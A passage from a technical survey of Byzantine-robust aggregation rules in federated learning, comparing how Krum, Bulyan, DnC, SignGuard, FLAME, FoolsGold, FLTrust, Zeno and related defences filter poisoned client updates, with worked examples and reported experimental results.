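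An example with seven clients shows how the worst case that Bareilles and colleagues construct for Multi-Krum works. Suppose the five honest clients send −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0, and the two malicious clients both send a number just below 1. The malicious values are slightly closer to the zeros than the −1s are, so Multi-Krum drops the −1s. The honest mean is −0.4 but the aggregate is almost +0.4, so the model takes a step of nearly the right size in the wrong direction.

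Bareilles and colleagues call their result the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. *Supplementary proofs*, an earlier technical report for the AggregaThor training system, proved the weaker property that training with Multi-Krum converges despite malicious clients. Their 2026 result adds a bound on the error in each round.

The original experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Blanchard and colleagues trained a small neural network as a spam filter with 20 clients and batches of three examples. When a third of the clients sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 200, the plain mean failed to converge, while Krum learned as if there were no attack. In another test, 45% of clients sent an accurate gradient, reversed and greatly scaled up. With batches of 20, Krum was as accurate after 500 rounds as the plain mean was without an attack. If this test also used 20 clients,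 nine were malicious, one more than the theorem allows. With a third of the clients malicious, Multi-Krum with m = n − f learned as fast as the plain mean did without an attack.

Both attacks used very long vectors, which Krum handles well, as Xie and colleagues pointed out. NIPS accepted the paper in 2017 and published its reviews, in which reviewers raised other objections. They noted that Krum did far worse than the plain mean when there was no attacker, that the datasets were tiny, and that 500 rounds with batches of 100 did not amount to one full pass over MNIST. One reviewer concluded that a practitioner would use Krum only when sure of a heavy attack.

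### Other ways to find the outliers

Krum scores updates individually, whereas minimum-diameter averaging compares groups of them. Among all groups of n − f updates, the server finds the one whose two most distant members are closest together and averages it. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, call this rule Brute, while Dahan and Levy (2024), in *Fault Tolerant ML*, call it minimum-diameter averaging. It requires only n ≥ 2f + 1.

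The honest clients include a group of n − f updates, so the winning group is no wider than that one. When n ≥ 2f + 1, the winning group also contains at least one honest update, so any malicious update in it is no farther from that honest update than the greatest distance between two honest updates. In the seven-client case, this rule has the same weakness as Multi-Krum. The server selects the group from 0.75 to 1.1 because its width of 0.35 is smaller than the honest group's 0.4, and the average is again 0.91.

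The computation required makes the rule impractical beyond small federations. With 57 clients and f = 27, there are about 1.4 × 10^16 groups, and El Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that a server checking a billion groups per second would need more than five months for one round.

FABA (Xia et al., 2019) removes outliers one by one. The server averages all the updates, drops the one farthest from that average, and repeats this with the remaining updates until it has dropped as many as it assumes to be malicious. It then averages the rest.

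FABA recomputes the average after each removal, which can change which updates it drops. With −5 and 0.5 among the seven updates, the initial average is 0.07, and the two updates farthest from it are −5 and the honest 1.2. A server that dropped both at once would keep 0.5 and get an average of 0.86. FABA drops only −5, finds that the remaining six average 0.92, and then drops 0.5, which is now the farthest away. With 0.75 in place of 0.5, FABA drops −5 and then 1.2 and gets 0.91, like the other rules.

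FABA depends on an honest majority. If a share δ of the clients sends the same vector at a distance D from a tight honest cluster, the average lies δD from the honest updates and (1 − δ)D from the malicious ones. The malicious updates are therefore farther from the average only when δ is below one half. Xia and colleagues prove that training with FABA converges. They report accuracy close to that of training without attackers and greater efficiency than earlier algorithms.

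Dahan and Levy replace the average with a reference point that extreme values affect less. Their method first runs any robust aggregator, such as the coordinate-wise median, then averages the n − f updates closest to its output. In the seven-client case, using the median as the reference removes the malicious value whether it is −5 or 0.5, since the median is 0.9 either way. The method takes no more computation than FABA and, unlike FABA, does not need to recompute anything. But the median is a less precise reference here. The server now keeps a malicious value just above 0.6 and removes 1.2 instead, because 0.6 and 1.2 are equally far from 0.9. Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing also aim to improve an existing rule, but they average updates before applying it.

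The simplest filter drops the f longest updates. It does not measure distances between updates, and its cut-off depends on the updates received, unlike the fixed limit that Sun and colleagues considered. If at most f clients are malicious, a malicious update can survive only if the server drops an honest update that is at least as long. No surviving malicious update is therefore longer than the longest honest one.

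The filter ignores the direction of an update. When the two malicious clients send −5 and 0.5, it drops −5 and 1.2, the two longest updates, and the aggregate is 0.86. If −1 replaces −5, the filter drops the honest 1.2 and 1.1 and keeps both malicious values, and the aggregate falls to 0.44. Multi-Krum would have dropped both −1 and 0.5. Removal by length suits a server that mainly needs protection from very large updates. When attackers match the honest lengths, it tends to remove the honest clients with the largest updates.

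### A single poisoned coordinate and Bulyan

A distance adds up the differences in all coordinates, so a small difference in every coordinate can produce the same distance as a huge difference in one. El Mhamdi and colleagues exploit this with an attack in which every malicious client sends the honest mean with a large number γ added to one coordinate.

In the 10,000-coordinate example, such an update lies √(1.0² + γ²) from a typical honest one, and two honest updates lie 1.41 apart. The attacker can therefore raise γ to about 1.0 without standing out, which puts the malicious value in that coordinate a hundred standard deviations from the honest mean. The largest γ that escapes notice grows with the square root of the number of coordinates. For Krum it also grows with f, because the malicious updates are identical and lower one another's scores. Measuring distance by the largest difference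 in any coordinate does not help, because the attacker can then shift every coordinate slightly.

Bulyan, proposed by El Mhamdi and colleagues, selects whole updates and then filters the values in each coordinate. The server runs a rule such as Krum, moves the chosen update to a selected set, and repeats this on the remaining updates until the set holds θ = n − 2f updates. For each coordinate, it then averages the θ − 2f selected values closest to the median of all θ.

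Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3 clients to tolerate f malicious ones, so it needs seven clients for f = 1 and eleven for f = 2. The selected set then holds at least 2f + 3 updates, of which at most f are malicious, and at least three values per coordinate remain for the average. El Mhamdi and colleagues argue that this requirement leaves enough updates for every run of Krum, but the last run starts with only 2f + 1, below Krum's own minimum of 2f + 3.

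El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that each coordinate of Bulyan's output differs from that of an honest update by an expected amount of order s/√d, where s is the length of the noise. In the example this is about 0.01, or one standard deviation instead of a hundred. That is still more than three times the honest mean in that coordinate, and Baruch and colleagues attack with small shifts that stay within this range.

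The original experiments, now mainly of historical interest, used a network with about 80,000 parameters on MNIST and one with about a million on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, with 27 of 57 clients malicious, 50 rounds of the one-coordinate attack left Krum's model useless for at least the next 950 rounds. On CIFAR-10, with 18 of 39 clients malicious throughout, Krum lost 33% of its accuracy. Minimum-diameter averaging withstood both attacks, but it was tested with only 11 clients and larger batches, which favours it in the comparison.

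El Mhamdi and colleagues tested Bulyan with 39 clients, nine of them malicious. On both datasets, it was as accurate as averaging only the honest updates. Krum failed on MNIST at a learning rate of 1. At 0.2 it withstood the attack but learned slowly. The harm from one large coordinate therefore depends on the learning rate.

### Divide-and-Conquer

Later attacks targeted the distance test directly. Zhang and colleagues describe two, Min-Max and Min-Sum, that push the malicious update as far as possible in a harmful direction. Min-Max keeps the update's largest distance to an honest one within the largest distance between two honest ones, and Min-Sum puts a similar limit on the sum of squared distances. In the 10,000-coordinate example, Min-Max allows a shift of about 1.0 against the honest mean. With three malicious clients in ten, that is enough to cancel the whole step even under the plain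 mean.

Both attacks come from Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, who also propose a defence, Divide-and-Conquer (DnC). It uses the fact that the malicious clients shift together. The server repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a random subset of the coordinates and keeps only those values of every update.
2. It subtracts the average of the updates from each of them, which is called centring.
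3. It finds the top singular direction v, the direction along which the centred updates differ most.
4. It gives each update the score ⟨g_i − average, v⟩², its squared projection on that direction.
5. It marks the c·f updates with the highest scores for removal, where c is a setting.

Finally, the server averages only the updates that were kept in every repetition. The random subset makes the calculation manageable for models with millions of parameters.

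Suppose f malicious clients all send the honest mean plus the same shift, of length L, and each honest update lies at a distance s from the honest mean in a direction unrelated to the others. The total squared projection along the direction that separates the two groups is then

(f/n)·s² + f(1 − f/n)·L²

while a direction that contains only honest noise gives about s². The shift wins when L is greater than about s/√f. Noise does not add up across clients in any one direction, whereas a common shift does, so a shift that is too small for a distance test can still dominate here.

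DnC catches the earlier attack, in which 12 of 50 clients sent malicious updates that passed a distance test. The attack shifts every coordinate by 0.34 standard deviations, so the shift has a length of 0.34s. The formula gives about 1.3s² for the direction of the shift, compared with about 1.1s² for the strongest direction of noise, so v points along the shift. The malicious updates then have squared projections onto v about ten times as large as those of the honest updates, and DnC removes them.

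The shift stays hidden when few clients are malicious. With two malicious clients among ten, the same shift gives only 0.39s², so the top direction reflects noise and DnC drops updates more or less at random. In the ten-client example with three malicious clients, the reversed mean has a shift of 0.6, barely above the boundary of 0.58. The stronger Min-Max version has a shift of 1.0 and is clearly visible.

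Other conditions can hide a shift. If honest clients hold very different data, their differences may be larger than the shift, and the top direction then separates one kind of honest client from another. A shift confined to one coordinate is visible only if the random subset includes that coordinate. When 10,000 coordinates are sampled from a million, each repetition has a 1% chance of including it. More repetitions make this more likely but can also remove more honest clients, since a client is kept only if every repetition keeps it.

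An attacker can also sacrifice one client to protect the others. If one malicious client sends an enormous vector, v points along that vector, and the scores of the other malicious updates barely reflect their own shift. The seven-client case has only one coordinate and therefore one direction, so DnC drops the updates farthest from the initial average. With c = 1, it drops −5 and the honest 1.2 but keeps the malicious 0.5. FABA avoids this mistake by recomputing the average after each removal, whereas each repetition of DnC starts again from all the updates. Limiting the length of updates beforehand would weaken this attack.

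Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, who introduced DnC, report that it was 2.5 to 12 times as resilient as earlier robust rules across several datasets and models. They first tested it largely against their own new attacks, which were designed to defeat those earlier rules and reduced accuracy 1.5 to 60 times as much as previous attacks.

### Choosing f

All of these methods need an estimate of f, and they use it in different ways.

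| Method | Requirement | Largest f with 50 clients | What the server averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | n > 2f + 2 | 23 | one update |
| Multi-Krum | n > 2f + 2 | 23 | usually n − f updates |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 24 | n − f updates |
| Bulyan | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 11 | n − 4f values per coordinate |
| FABA | honest majority | 24 | n − f updates |
| Removal of the longest | honest majority | 24 | n − f updates |
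| DnC | honest majority | 24 | at most n − c·f updates |

One reviewer of the Krum paper called the choice m = n − f strongly omniscient, because it assumes that the server knows how many clients are malicious, and asked for tests with other values of m.

If the estimate of f is too low, the filter has to keep malicious updates. With f = 1 in the seven-client case, Multi-Krum drops −5 but keeps 0.5, and the aggregate is 0.92. Krum is less sensitive to this error because it outputs only one update, but a low estimate makes its scores include more distant neighbours, which malicious clients can influence.

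If the estimate is too high, the server discards honest updates in every round. El Mhamdi and colleagues measured this effect for Bulyan with 39 honest clients and f set to 9, where only three values per coordinate reach the average. With small batches, the model learned more slowly than under the plain mean, but the gap became small at about 24 images per batch on MNIST and 36 on CIFAR-10. Larger batches help because each remaining update is less noisy.

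## Selecting updates by direction, sign and cluster

Direction separates honest updates from the reversed honest mean better than distance does. In the example with 10,000 coordinates, the cosine similarity is about 0.08 between two honest updates and about −0.29 between an honest update and the reversed mean. Several filters therefore compare angles or signs, and most of them sort the updates into clusters. With clustering, the server does not need to know f, but it has to decide which cluster to trust.

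### Sign counts

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) introduced SignGuard in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*. The idea comes partly from signSGD, a training method in which clients send only the sign of each gradient coordinate and the model still learns with little loss of accuracy. If signs carry that much information, a damaging attack should change many of them.

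Counting signs can expose the small-shift attack when distance and cosine similarity do not. Suppose the honest mean is 0.003 in every coordinate and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. About 62% of the values in an honest update are then positive, and this share varies by only about half a percentage point between clients. If 12 malicious clients average the 38 honest updates and subtract 0.34 standard deviations, or 0.0034, from every coordinate, the resulting update has a mean of −0.0004 and only about 40% of its values are positive. Its distance from an honest update is not unusual, and its cosine similarity with one is about 0.08, the same as between two honest updates.

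SignGuard works as follows:

1. The server finds the median length M of the updates and passes those between 0.1M and 3M.
2. It picks 10% of the coordinates at random and computes each update's shares of positive, negative and zero values there.
3. It clusters the updates by these shares with Mean-Shift, an algorithm that sets the number of clusters itself, and passes the largest cluster.
4. It keeps the updates that passed both tests, shortens any longer than M to length M, and averages them.

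SignGuard assumes that most clients are honest. Its variant SignGuard-Sim adds a fourth clustering feature, each update's cosine similarity with a stand-in for the correct gradient, such as the previous round's aggregate.

Xu and colleagues tested both versions with 50 clients, 10 of them malicious, and IID data. The table gives each rule's best accuracy during training on CIFAR-10. They designed the ByzMean attack themselves. In it, half of the malicious clients send a small-shift update, and the other half send updates that make the plain mean equal to that update.

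| Rule | No attack | Small shift | Min-Max | Reversed updates | ByzMean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 93.2% | 55.9% | 23.8% | 79.6% | 17.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 93.1% | 42.6% | 21.2% | 92.4% | 50.4% |
| DnC | 92.7% | 47.4% | 52.9% | 84.8% | 36.6% |
| SignGuard | 93.0% | 92.9% | 92.6% | 88.6% | 92.5% |
| SignGuard-Sim | 93.2% | 92.6% | 92.6% | 92.5% | 92.3% |

Multi-Krum and DnC did badly even though they were given the number of malicious clients. DnC's failure against the small shift is consistent with the formula for its top direction. With 10 malicious clients out of 50 and a shift of 0.3s, where s is the standard deviation, the shift contributes 10 × 0.8 × 0.09s² = 0.72s². The strongest noise contributes roughly 1.1s², so the top direction would follow the noise rather than the shift.

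SignGuard was weakest against reversed updates. In this network, about half of an honest update's coordinates are positive, so reversing all the signs barely changes the counts of positive and negative coordinates. Under this attack, the server kept 69% of the honest updates and 39% of the malicious ones, which lowered the malicious share only from 20% to about 12%. SignGuard-Sim kept 76% of the honest updates and 10% of the malicious ones, which lowered the malicious share to about 3%. But it drops more than a fifth of honest updates under every attack, while plain SignGuard usually drops about 4%.

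The same weakness probably extends to some small shifts. The small-shift and Min-Max attacks in these tests subtract something from every coordinate, which always lowers the share of positive coordinates. If half the coordinates have a positive mean and half a negative one, an attacker can instead shift each coordinate against the sign of its own mean. In the example, 40% of the first half and 60% of the second half would then be positive, or 50% overall, as in an honest update. Xu and colleagues found that SignGuard held up against attackers who switch to a random attack at each epoch, but they left attacks designed around the filter to future work.

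SignGuard-Sim needs both the length test and the clustering. With only the length test, it reached 57% accuracy against the small shift. With only the clustering, it reached 25% when malicious clients reversed their updates and multiplied them by 100. With both, accuracy was above 92% against each attack.

### A cluster that holds a majority

*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger et al., 2021) defends against backdoors. Earlier defences such as Auror split the updates into two groups and drop the smaller one. An attacker can exploit this by making some of its clients send random vectors. The split then separates the random vectors from everything else, leaving the backdoored updates in the larger group with the honest ones. When there is no attack, the forced split still drops honest clients.

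FLAME instead lets the data decide how many updates to drop:

1. The server computes the cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine similarity, between every pair of clients.
2. It runs HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions and marks the rest as outliers, with a minimum cluster size of n/2 + 1. Two clusters of that size cannot exist, so there is at most one, and the server drops everything outside it.
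3. It shortens the remaining updates to the median length M of all n updates, including the dropped ones.
4. It averages them and adds random Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation proportional to M, to the new model.

In the ten-client example, the seven honest updates are about 0.92 from one another in cosine distance and 1.29 from the reversed mean. The three reversed copies are identical but too few to form a cluster, so the server should drop exactly those three. The 12 small-shift updates above would probably survive, because they are as close to honest updates as honest updates are to each other. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues accept such misses because they want the clustering to remove the most damaging updates and leave the rest to clipping and noise. Their proof that noise removes backdoors covers only linear models, and for neural networks they rely on experiments.

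The published algorithm measures the cosine distance between the clients' whole models, whose angles change when an attacker scales up an update. Cosine distance between the updates themselves resists scaled-up attacks, because multiplying an update by a constant does not change its angle.

The experiments cover next-word prediction on Reddit posts, CIFAR-10 with 100 clients (20 of them malicious), and malware detection in the network traffic of household devices. The constrain-and-scale attack trains a backdoor while limiting how far the model deviates from honest ones. The distributed attack splits the trigger among several clients, and the edge-case attack uses rare inputs.

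| Data and attack | Attack success, plain mean | Attack success, FLAME | Accuracy, plain mean | Accuracy, FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, constrain-and-scale | 100% | 0% | 22.6% | 22.3% |
| Device traffic, constrain-and-scale | 100% | 0% | 100% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10, constrain-and-scale | 81.9% | 0% | 89.8% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-10, distributed | 93.8% | 3.2% | 57.4% | 76.2% |
| CIFAR-10, edge-case | 42.8% | 4.0% | 84.3% | 79.3% |

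The clustering is much less precise than these results suggest. On Reddit, only 22% of the updates the clustering removed were malicious, though all those it kept were honest. With very non-IID data on CIFAR-10, it missed the malicious updates. The backdoor still failed, but accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues also tested FLAME against attackers who know how it filters updates. In the hardest case, 80 of 200 clients were malicious, and each poisoned a different share of its data, between 5% and 20%, so that the malicious models filled the gap between the two groups. With clustering alone, the attack succeeded every time. None of the removed updates were malicious and only 33% of those kept were honest, which implies that the server dropped about 80 of the 120 honest clients and raised the malicious share from 40% to about 67%. With clipping and noise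 added, the clustering was almost as inaccurate, but the attack success rate was 0% and accuracy was 100%. FLAME also stopped attackers who planted up to eight backdoors at once or added noise to hide their models. All of these tests used the device-traffic data, so they are weaker evidence about larger models, where noise may do more harm.

### Clients that are too similar

FoolsGold, introduced in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018), defends against an attacker who joins under many false identities, called sybils, and can therefore outnumber the honest clients. In the paper's example, ten honest clients each hold images of a different digit, and the sybils hold images of 1 labelled as 7. One sybil makes the model read 36% of 1s as 7s, and two raise this to 96%. Any rule that trusts the majority fails once there are enough sybils. FoolsGold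 instead assumes that because sybils share a goal, their updates resemble one another more than those of honest clients with different data do.

The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far, which averages out the noise in single updates, and compares these sums:

1. It computes the cosine similarity between every two clients' sums, giving more weight to the output-layer parameters that matter most to the model's predictions.
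2. For each client i, it finds v_i, the highest similarity with any other client.
3. If client j has a higher v_j than client i, the server multiplies i's similarity with j by v_i/v_j. Fung and colleagues call this pardoning, because it protects an honest client that happens to resemble a sybil.
4. It sets α_i to 1 minus client i's highest remaining similarity, and divides by the largest α so that at least one client has α = 1.
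5. It replaces α_i with κ(ln(α_i/(1 − α_i)) + 0.5), cut off at 0 and 1, and uses the result as the client's weight. The constant κ is 1 in the experiments.

This method formally re-weights clients, but its last step removes many of them. With κ = 1, a client gets no weight if α is below about 0.38 and full weight if α is above about 0.62. Suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.95 with each other, one honest client has a similarity of 0.7 with one of them, and another honest client resembles no other client. Without pardoning, the first honest client has α = 0.3 and the server drops it. With pardoning, its similarity falls to 0.52 and α rises to 0.48, so it keeps a weight of about 0.44, while the sybils get zero.

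Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on images, network intrusion records and product reviews, mostly with each class held by a single honest client. It stopped an attack by 990 sybils against ten honest clients on MNIST, whereas Multi-Krum failed above 33% sybils. In these tests the server compared only the current round's updates, except in experiments on the use of past updates. FoolsGold did worst against a lone attacker, whose updates resemble no other client's. Combining it with Multi-Krum (f = 1) stopped a simultaneous attack by a lone attacker and a group of five sybils, which neither method could stop alone.

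They also designed attacks against the defense. Two sybils can add a random vector to one update and subtract it from the other, which makes the updates look different while their sum stays the same. On MNIST this worked when the server compared all parameters and failed when it compared only the most important 10% or fewer. Sybils can also send poisoned updates only when their similarity is below a threshold. This attack can succeed, but at a threshold of 0.01 it needs at least ten sybils for every honest client that holds the targeted class.

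FoolsGold's assumption can also fail because honest clients resemble one another. In the 10,000-coordinate example, suppose all honest clients have the same mean in every round. After 100 rounds, each client's sum has a mean part of length 30 and a noise part of length 10, so two honest sums have a similarity of about 0.9. If nobody attacks, all the α values are equal and the rescaling restores everyone's full weight. If one attacker joins with a similarity of 0.2 to the rest, it gets full weight and every honest client gets none. The comparison by Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues fits this pattern. Under the constrain-and-scale attack, FoolsGold reduced the attack success rate to 0% on Reddit, where users write very differently. On CIFAR-10, where clients held similar data, the rate stayed at 100% and accuracy fell to 52%.

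On CIFAR-10 with another network, *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) found FoolsGold much more resistant to sybils than the plain mean. The paper also notes that the number of comparisons FoolsGold makes grows with the square of the number of clients, and that the server must store a vector for each client.

| | Trust the largest cluster (SignGuard, FLAME) | Suspect similar clients (FoolsGold) |
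|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Honest updates outnumber malicious ones and lie close together | Honest updates differ more than those of colluding clients |
| Malicious share it can bear | Below one half | No fixed limit |
| Attack that defeats it | A majority of sybils, or malicious updates that bridge the gap to the honest ones | A lone attacker, or many sybils that vary their updates |
| Honest clients most at risk | Those with unusual data | Those with similar data |

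Copying one honest client causes problems under both assumptions. A majority cluster that contains the honest client also contains its copies. FoolsGold removes both the copies and the original, because pardoning cannot help when they are equally similar to each other. An attacker can therefore silence any client whose updates it can see.

### Looking at part of an update

*FedGrad* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) applies both assumptions in turn and looks only at the last layer, where training labels leave the clearest trace. For a single example, the gradient there is again (p − t)xᵀ, with x now the output of the previous layer. The labelled class's row has a negative factor, p − 1, and every other row has a positive factor, p. If the values in x are not negative, as is common, the signs show which label the client trained on. Malicious clients that plant the same backdoor change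 the same rows in the same direction.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues observe that in early training rounds, honest clients with non-IID data differ from each other while malicious clients look alike, as FoolsGold assumes. In later rounds, honest models draw closer together, as a majority filter assumes. Their defense, FedGrad, has one filtering stage for each situation and also uses the relationships between clients in earlier rounds. They report that it identified almost all malicious clients and kept the attack success rate below 8% without reducing accuracy, including against edge-case backdoors. Their attacker knows how the server works, so it could try to place the backdoor in earlier layers and keep its last layer close to an honest one.

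*AGRAMPLIFIER* (Gong, Shen and colleagues, 2023) adds a step before an existing filter and has two versions. One cuts each update into small square patches and keeps only the largest value in each. The other uses Grad-CAM, a technique for finding which parts of a network drive its decisions, to select the most important parts of the last convolutional layer. This version needs a small clean dataset on the server. The filter then compares these shorter vectors, which contain less noise and take less time to process. Over seven datasets, the average gains were about 40% in accuracy under attack, 39% in accuracy without an attack, and 11% in speed. Filters that compare distances gained the most, 66% under attack.

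The attackers in those tests knew every honest update. An informed attacker could still exploit the patch version, because it keeps the largest value in each patch rather than the value with the largest magnitude. For example, it reduces a patch with the values −5 and 0.1 to 0.1, which drops the −5 before filtering.

*FedSECA* (Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues, 2024) selects individual values instead of whole updates. The server first compares the signs of every pair of updates and counts two clients as agreeing if their signs match in more coordinates than they differ. A client's weight is the number of clients it agrees with, itself included, minus the number it disagrees with, divided by the total number of clients. The server sets negative weights to zero. It then shortens longer updates to the median length, caps each value at the median magnitude for its coordinate, and sets all but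 the largest 10% of each client's values to zero. Finally, it takes a weighted vote across clients on the sign of each coordinate and averages only the values with the winning sign.

In the five-client example from the first section, the honest clients all agree with one another and disagree with the fifth. Each honest client gets a weight of (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6 and the fifth gets zero. The chosen sign is positive in both coordinates. After shortening and capping, but without setting any values to zero, the aggregate is about (2.09, 2.25). Its inner product with the honest mean is 10.9, compared with 12.5 when the fifth update is simply removed. Averaging only the values with the chosen sign can distort the result when honest clients disagree about the sign. If they send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 in one coordinate, the honest mean is 0.1, but the average of the positive values is 0.2.

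Benjamin and colleagues tested seven attacks on three image datasets with five to seven clients, two of them malicious. FedSECA kept learning under all seven, whereas each of the ten other rules failed against at least one. It was less accurate than the plain mean on skin-lesion images, where fine detail matters. On CIFAR-10 without an attack, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81, compared with 0.88 when the server skipped the shortening, capping and zeroing. Under attack, skipping those steps gave scores of 0.03 against small shifts and 0.02 against scaled updates. Without the voting weights, the score under inner product manipulation was 0.02. With 64 clients, the method remained stable with up to 48% of them malicious. The attackers are allowed to know the aggregation rule, but the seven attacks are standard ones, and none targets the vote.

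### Filtering first, then a robust aggregator

SignGuard and FLAME both limit the size of the updates that survive their filters. The case for combining the two steps follows from a lower bound that Peng and colleagues proved on any aggregation rule's worst-case error. With three malicious clients in ten, the bound is 0.75. If a filter removes two of them and no honest clients, the malicious share falls to one in eight and the bound to 0.17. Filtering therefore lowers the minimum worst-case error, while the aggregator limits the harm from any malicious updates the filter missed.

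*FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) first sorts each client's model weights into 45 equal bands, which enlarges small differences. The server computes cosine similarities between the banded weights and runs a clustering method that can find one group or several. If the method finds more than one, the server splits the clients in two and drops the smaller group. For the remaining clients, it uses a fast Fourier transform (FFT) to estimate how the values in each coordinate are distributed and takes the most common value instead of the mean.

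The tests used 50 clients with non-IID handwritten characters, and attackers who did not know the aggregation rule. The table compares the second stage with a plain mean, both applied after the same filter.

| Attack and malicious share | Clients classified correctly | Accuracy, filter then mean | Accuracy, filter then FFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying one client, 10% | 94% | 77.5% | 83.6% |
| Copying one client, 40% | 82% | 59.2% | 81.5% |
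| Min-Max, 10% | 73% | 80.9% | 83.3% |
| Min-Max, 40% | 97% | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| Wrong labels, 40% | 100% | 84.9% | 83.9% |

The second stage, the FFT, helps most when the filter makes mistakes, raising accuracy by 22 percentage points in the worst case. When the filter is right, the FFT lowers accuracy by about one point. With the FFT alone, accuracy fell to about 78% against small-shift, Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks as the share of malicious clients grew. The banding step improved the detection of Min-Max and Min-Sum, but the filter caught every copying client only without it.

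FLAegis also drops honest clients when nobody attacks. In that setting it classified only 76% to 82% of clients correctly, so it removed about a fifth of them. The model's accuracy stayed at about 83%, close to the 84.5% of the plain mean, but the clients' data did not differ extremely, since each client had 47 of the 62 character classes on average.

Mármol Campos and colleagues retested plain SignGuard in the same setting. Against small shifts, it classified about 85% of clients correctly when up to 20% were malicious, and about 60% when more were. They attribute its weak results partly to its original evaluation on IID data, though Xu and colleagues had also tested SignGuard-Sim on non-IID data. Adding the FFT improved SignGuard's accuracy, but it still fell as the malicious share grew.

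A second stage cannot correct every filtering mistake. If the filter in the ten-client example removes three honest clients, three of the remaining seven are malicious, and the limit on the aggregator's error rises from 0.75 to its maximum of 1. In FLAME's hardest test, about two thirds of the updates left after filtering were malicious, so a median or a most-common-value rule would probably have returned a malicious value. Clipping and noise still worked because neither needs an honest majority among those updates. The server had set the clipping length from all 200 updates, 60% of which were honest.

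## Screening updates against trusted data or known honest clients

Most filters that compare clients only with one another need an honest majority. A server can avoid this requirement if it has outside information, such as a few correctly labelled examples or a short list of clients known to be honest. It uses this information to compute a trusted reference update, then screens the other updates against it. The number of malicious clients then matters much less, but the reference has to point in roughly the same direction as the honest mean.

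### The server's own update as a reference

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server collect a small clean dataset, which they call the root dataset. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It trains the current model on the root dataset, as a client would, and gets its own update g_0.
2. It gives each client's update a trust score s_i = max(0, cos(g_i, g_0)).
3. It rescales every update to the length of g_0.
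4. It averages the rescaled updates, using the trust scores as weights.

aggregate = Σ s_i (‖g_0‖/‖g_i‖) g_i / Σ s_i

Suppose g_0 has length 1 and three clients send updates whose cosines with g_0 are 0.8, 0.1 and −0.3. The second update is 50 times as long as each of the others.

| Cosine with g_0 | Length sent | Trust score | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.1 | 11% |
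| −0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The third update has a trust score of zero, so the server removes it. The second keeps a small weight, but rescaling keeps its length from adding to its influence. Its component perpendicular to g_0 would move the plain mean by about 16.6 but moves FLTrust's aggregate by only 0.11. The aggregate leaves out g_0, which would have a cosine of 1 and outweigh every client.

Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) use a simpler rule in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving and Publicly Auditable Federated Learning*. Their server drops every update whose cosine with g_0 is zero or negative, then takes the plain mean of g_0 and the remaining updates. It does not rescale the updates, so the update of length 50 would dominate the mean. They also suggest removing updates whose inner product with g_0 is too large.

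In the 10,000-coordinate example, suppose the server's update is as noisy as a client's. An honest update then has a cosine of about 0.08 with g_0, and that cosine is almost never negative. The reversed mean has a cosine of about −0.29, so FLTrust removes it even if nine clients in ten send it. FLTrust also removes the small-shift update that 12 of 50 clients send, which has a cosine of about 0.08 with each honest update but about −0.07 with g_0. The malicious clients build that update by averaging the honest ones, so it contains some of every honest client's noise but none of the server's.

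The test gets less reliable as the honest mean shrinks. If the mean's length falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the server drops about 16% of honest updates because their cosine with g_0 is negative. If a small root dataset also makes g_0 three times as noisy, the share rises to about 37%.

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on five image datasets and one of smartphone motion data, with attackers who knew the aggregation rule and every client's data and updates. FLTrust, using fewer than 100 root examples, was as accurate with 40% to 60% of clients malicious as FedAvg was without an attack. When 60% of clients colluded on MNIST in an attack optimised against FLTrust, its error rate was 4%, the same as FedAvg's with no attacker. An attack designed for Krum raised Krum's error rate from 10% to 90%.

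FLTrust did much less well in a later test on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, reported in *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It reached 80.6% accuracy without an attack, but with 10% of clients malicious it reached only 56.5% against small shifts and 53.4% against Min-Max. With 60% malicious, accuracy fell to about 20% under both attacks. One likely reason is that the honest mean in a real network is much larger in some coordinates than in others, so a shift can push most coordinates the wrong way and still leave a positive cosine. Rescaling may also help the attacker, because an average of honest updates is short. In the 10,000-coordinate example, the small-shift update has a length of 0.17, and FLTrust would stretch it about sixfold if its cosine were positive.

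### Measuring the loss

A server with data can also apply an update to the model and see whether the loss falls. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, published a rule of this kind a year before their work on inner product manipulation. The server gives each update the score

score(g_i) = f_S(w) − f_S(w − ηg_i) − ρ‖g_i‖²

where f_S is the average loss on a few examples. The first two terms estimate how much the update lowers the loss, and the last term penalises length. The server drops the b updates with the lowest scores and averages the others. It draws the examples after the updates arrive, so malicious clients cannot tailor their updates to them.

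The convergence proof needs only one honest client, provided that b is at least f and that f_S equals the true loss on average. Its bound on the change in loss per round contains the term

η(b − f + 1)(n − f)V / (n − b)²

where V is the variance of an honest update. With 20 clients, 12 of them malicious, and b = 12, this is ηV/8, the noise one would expect from averaging eight honest updates. With b = 16 it is 2.5ηV, or 20 times as much. The server can therefore tolerate a malicious majority, but the guarantee is much weaker if it overestimates the number of malicious clients.

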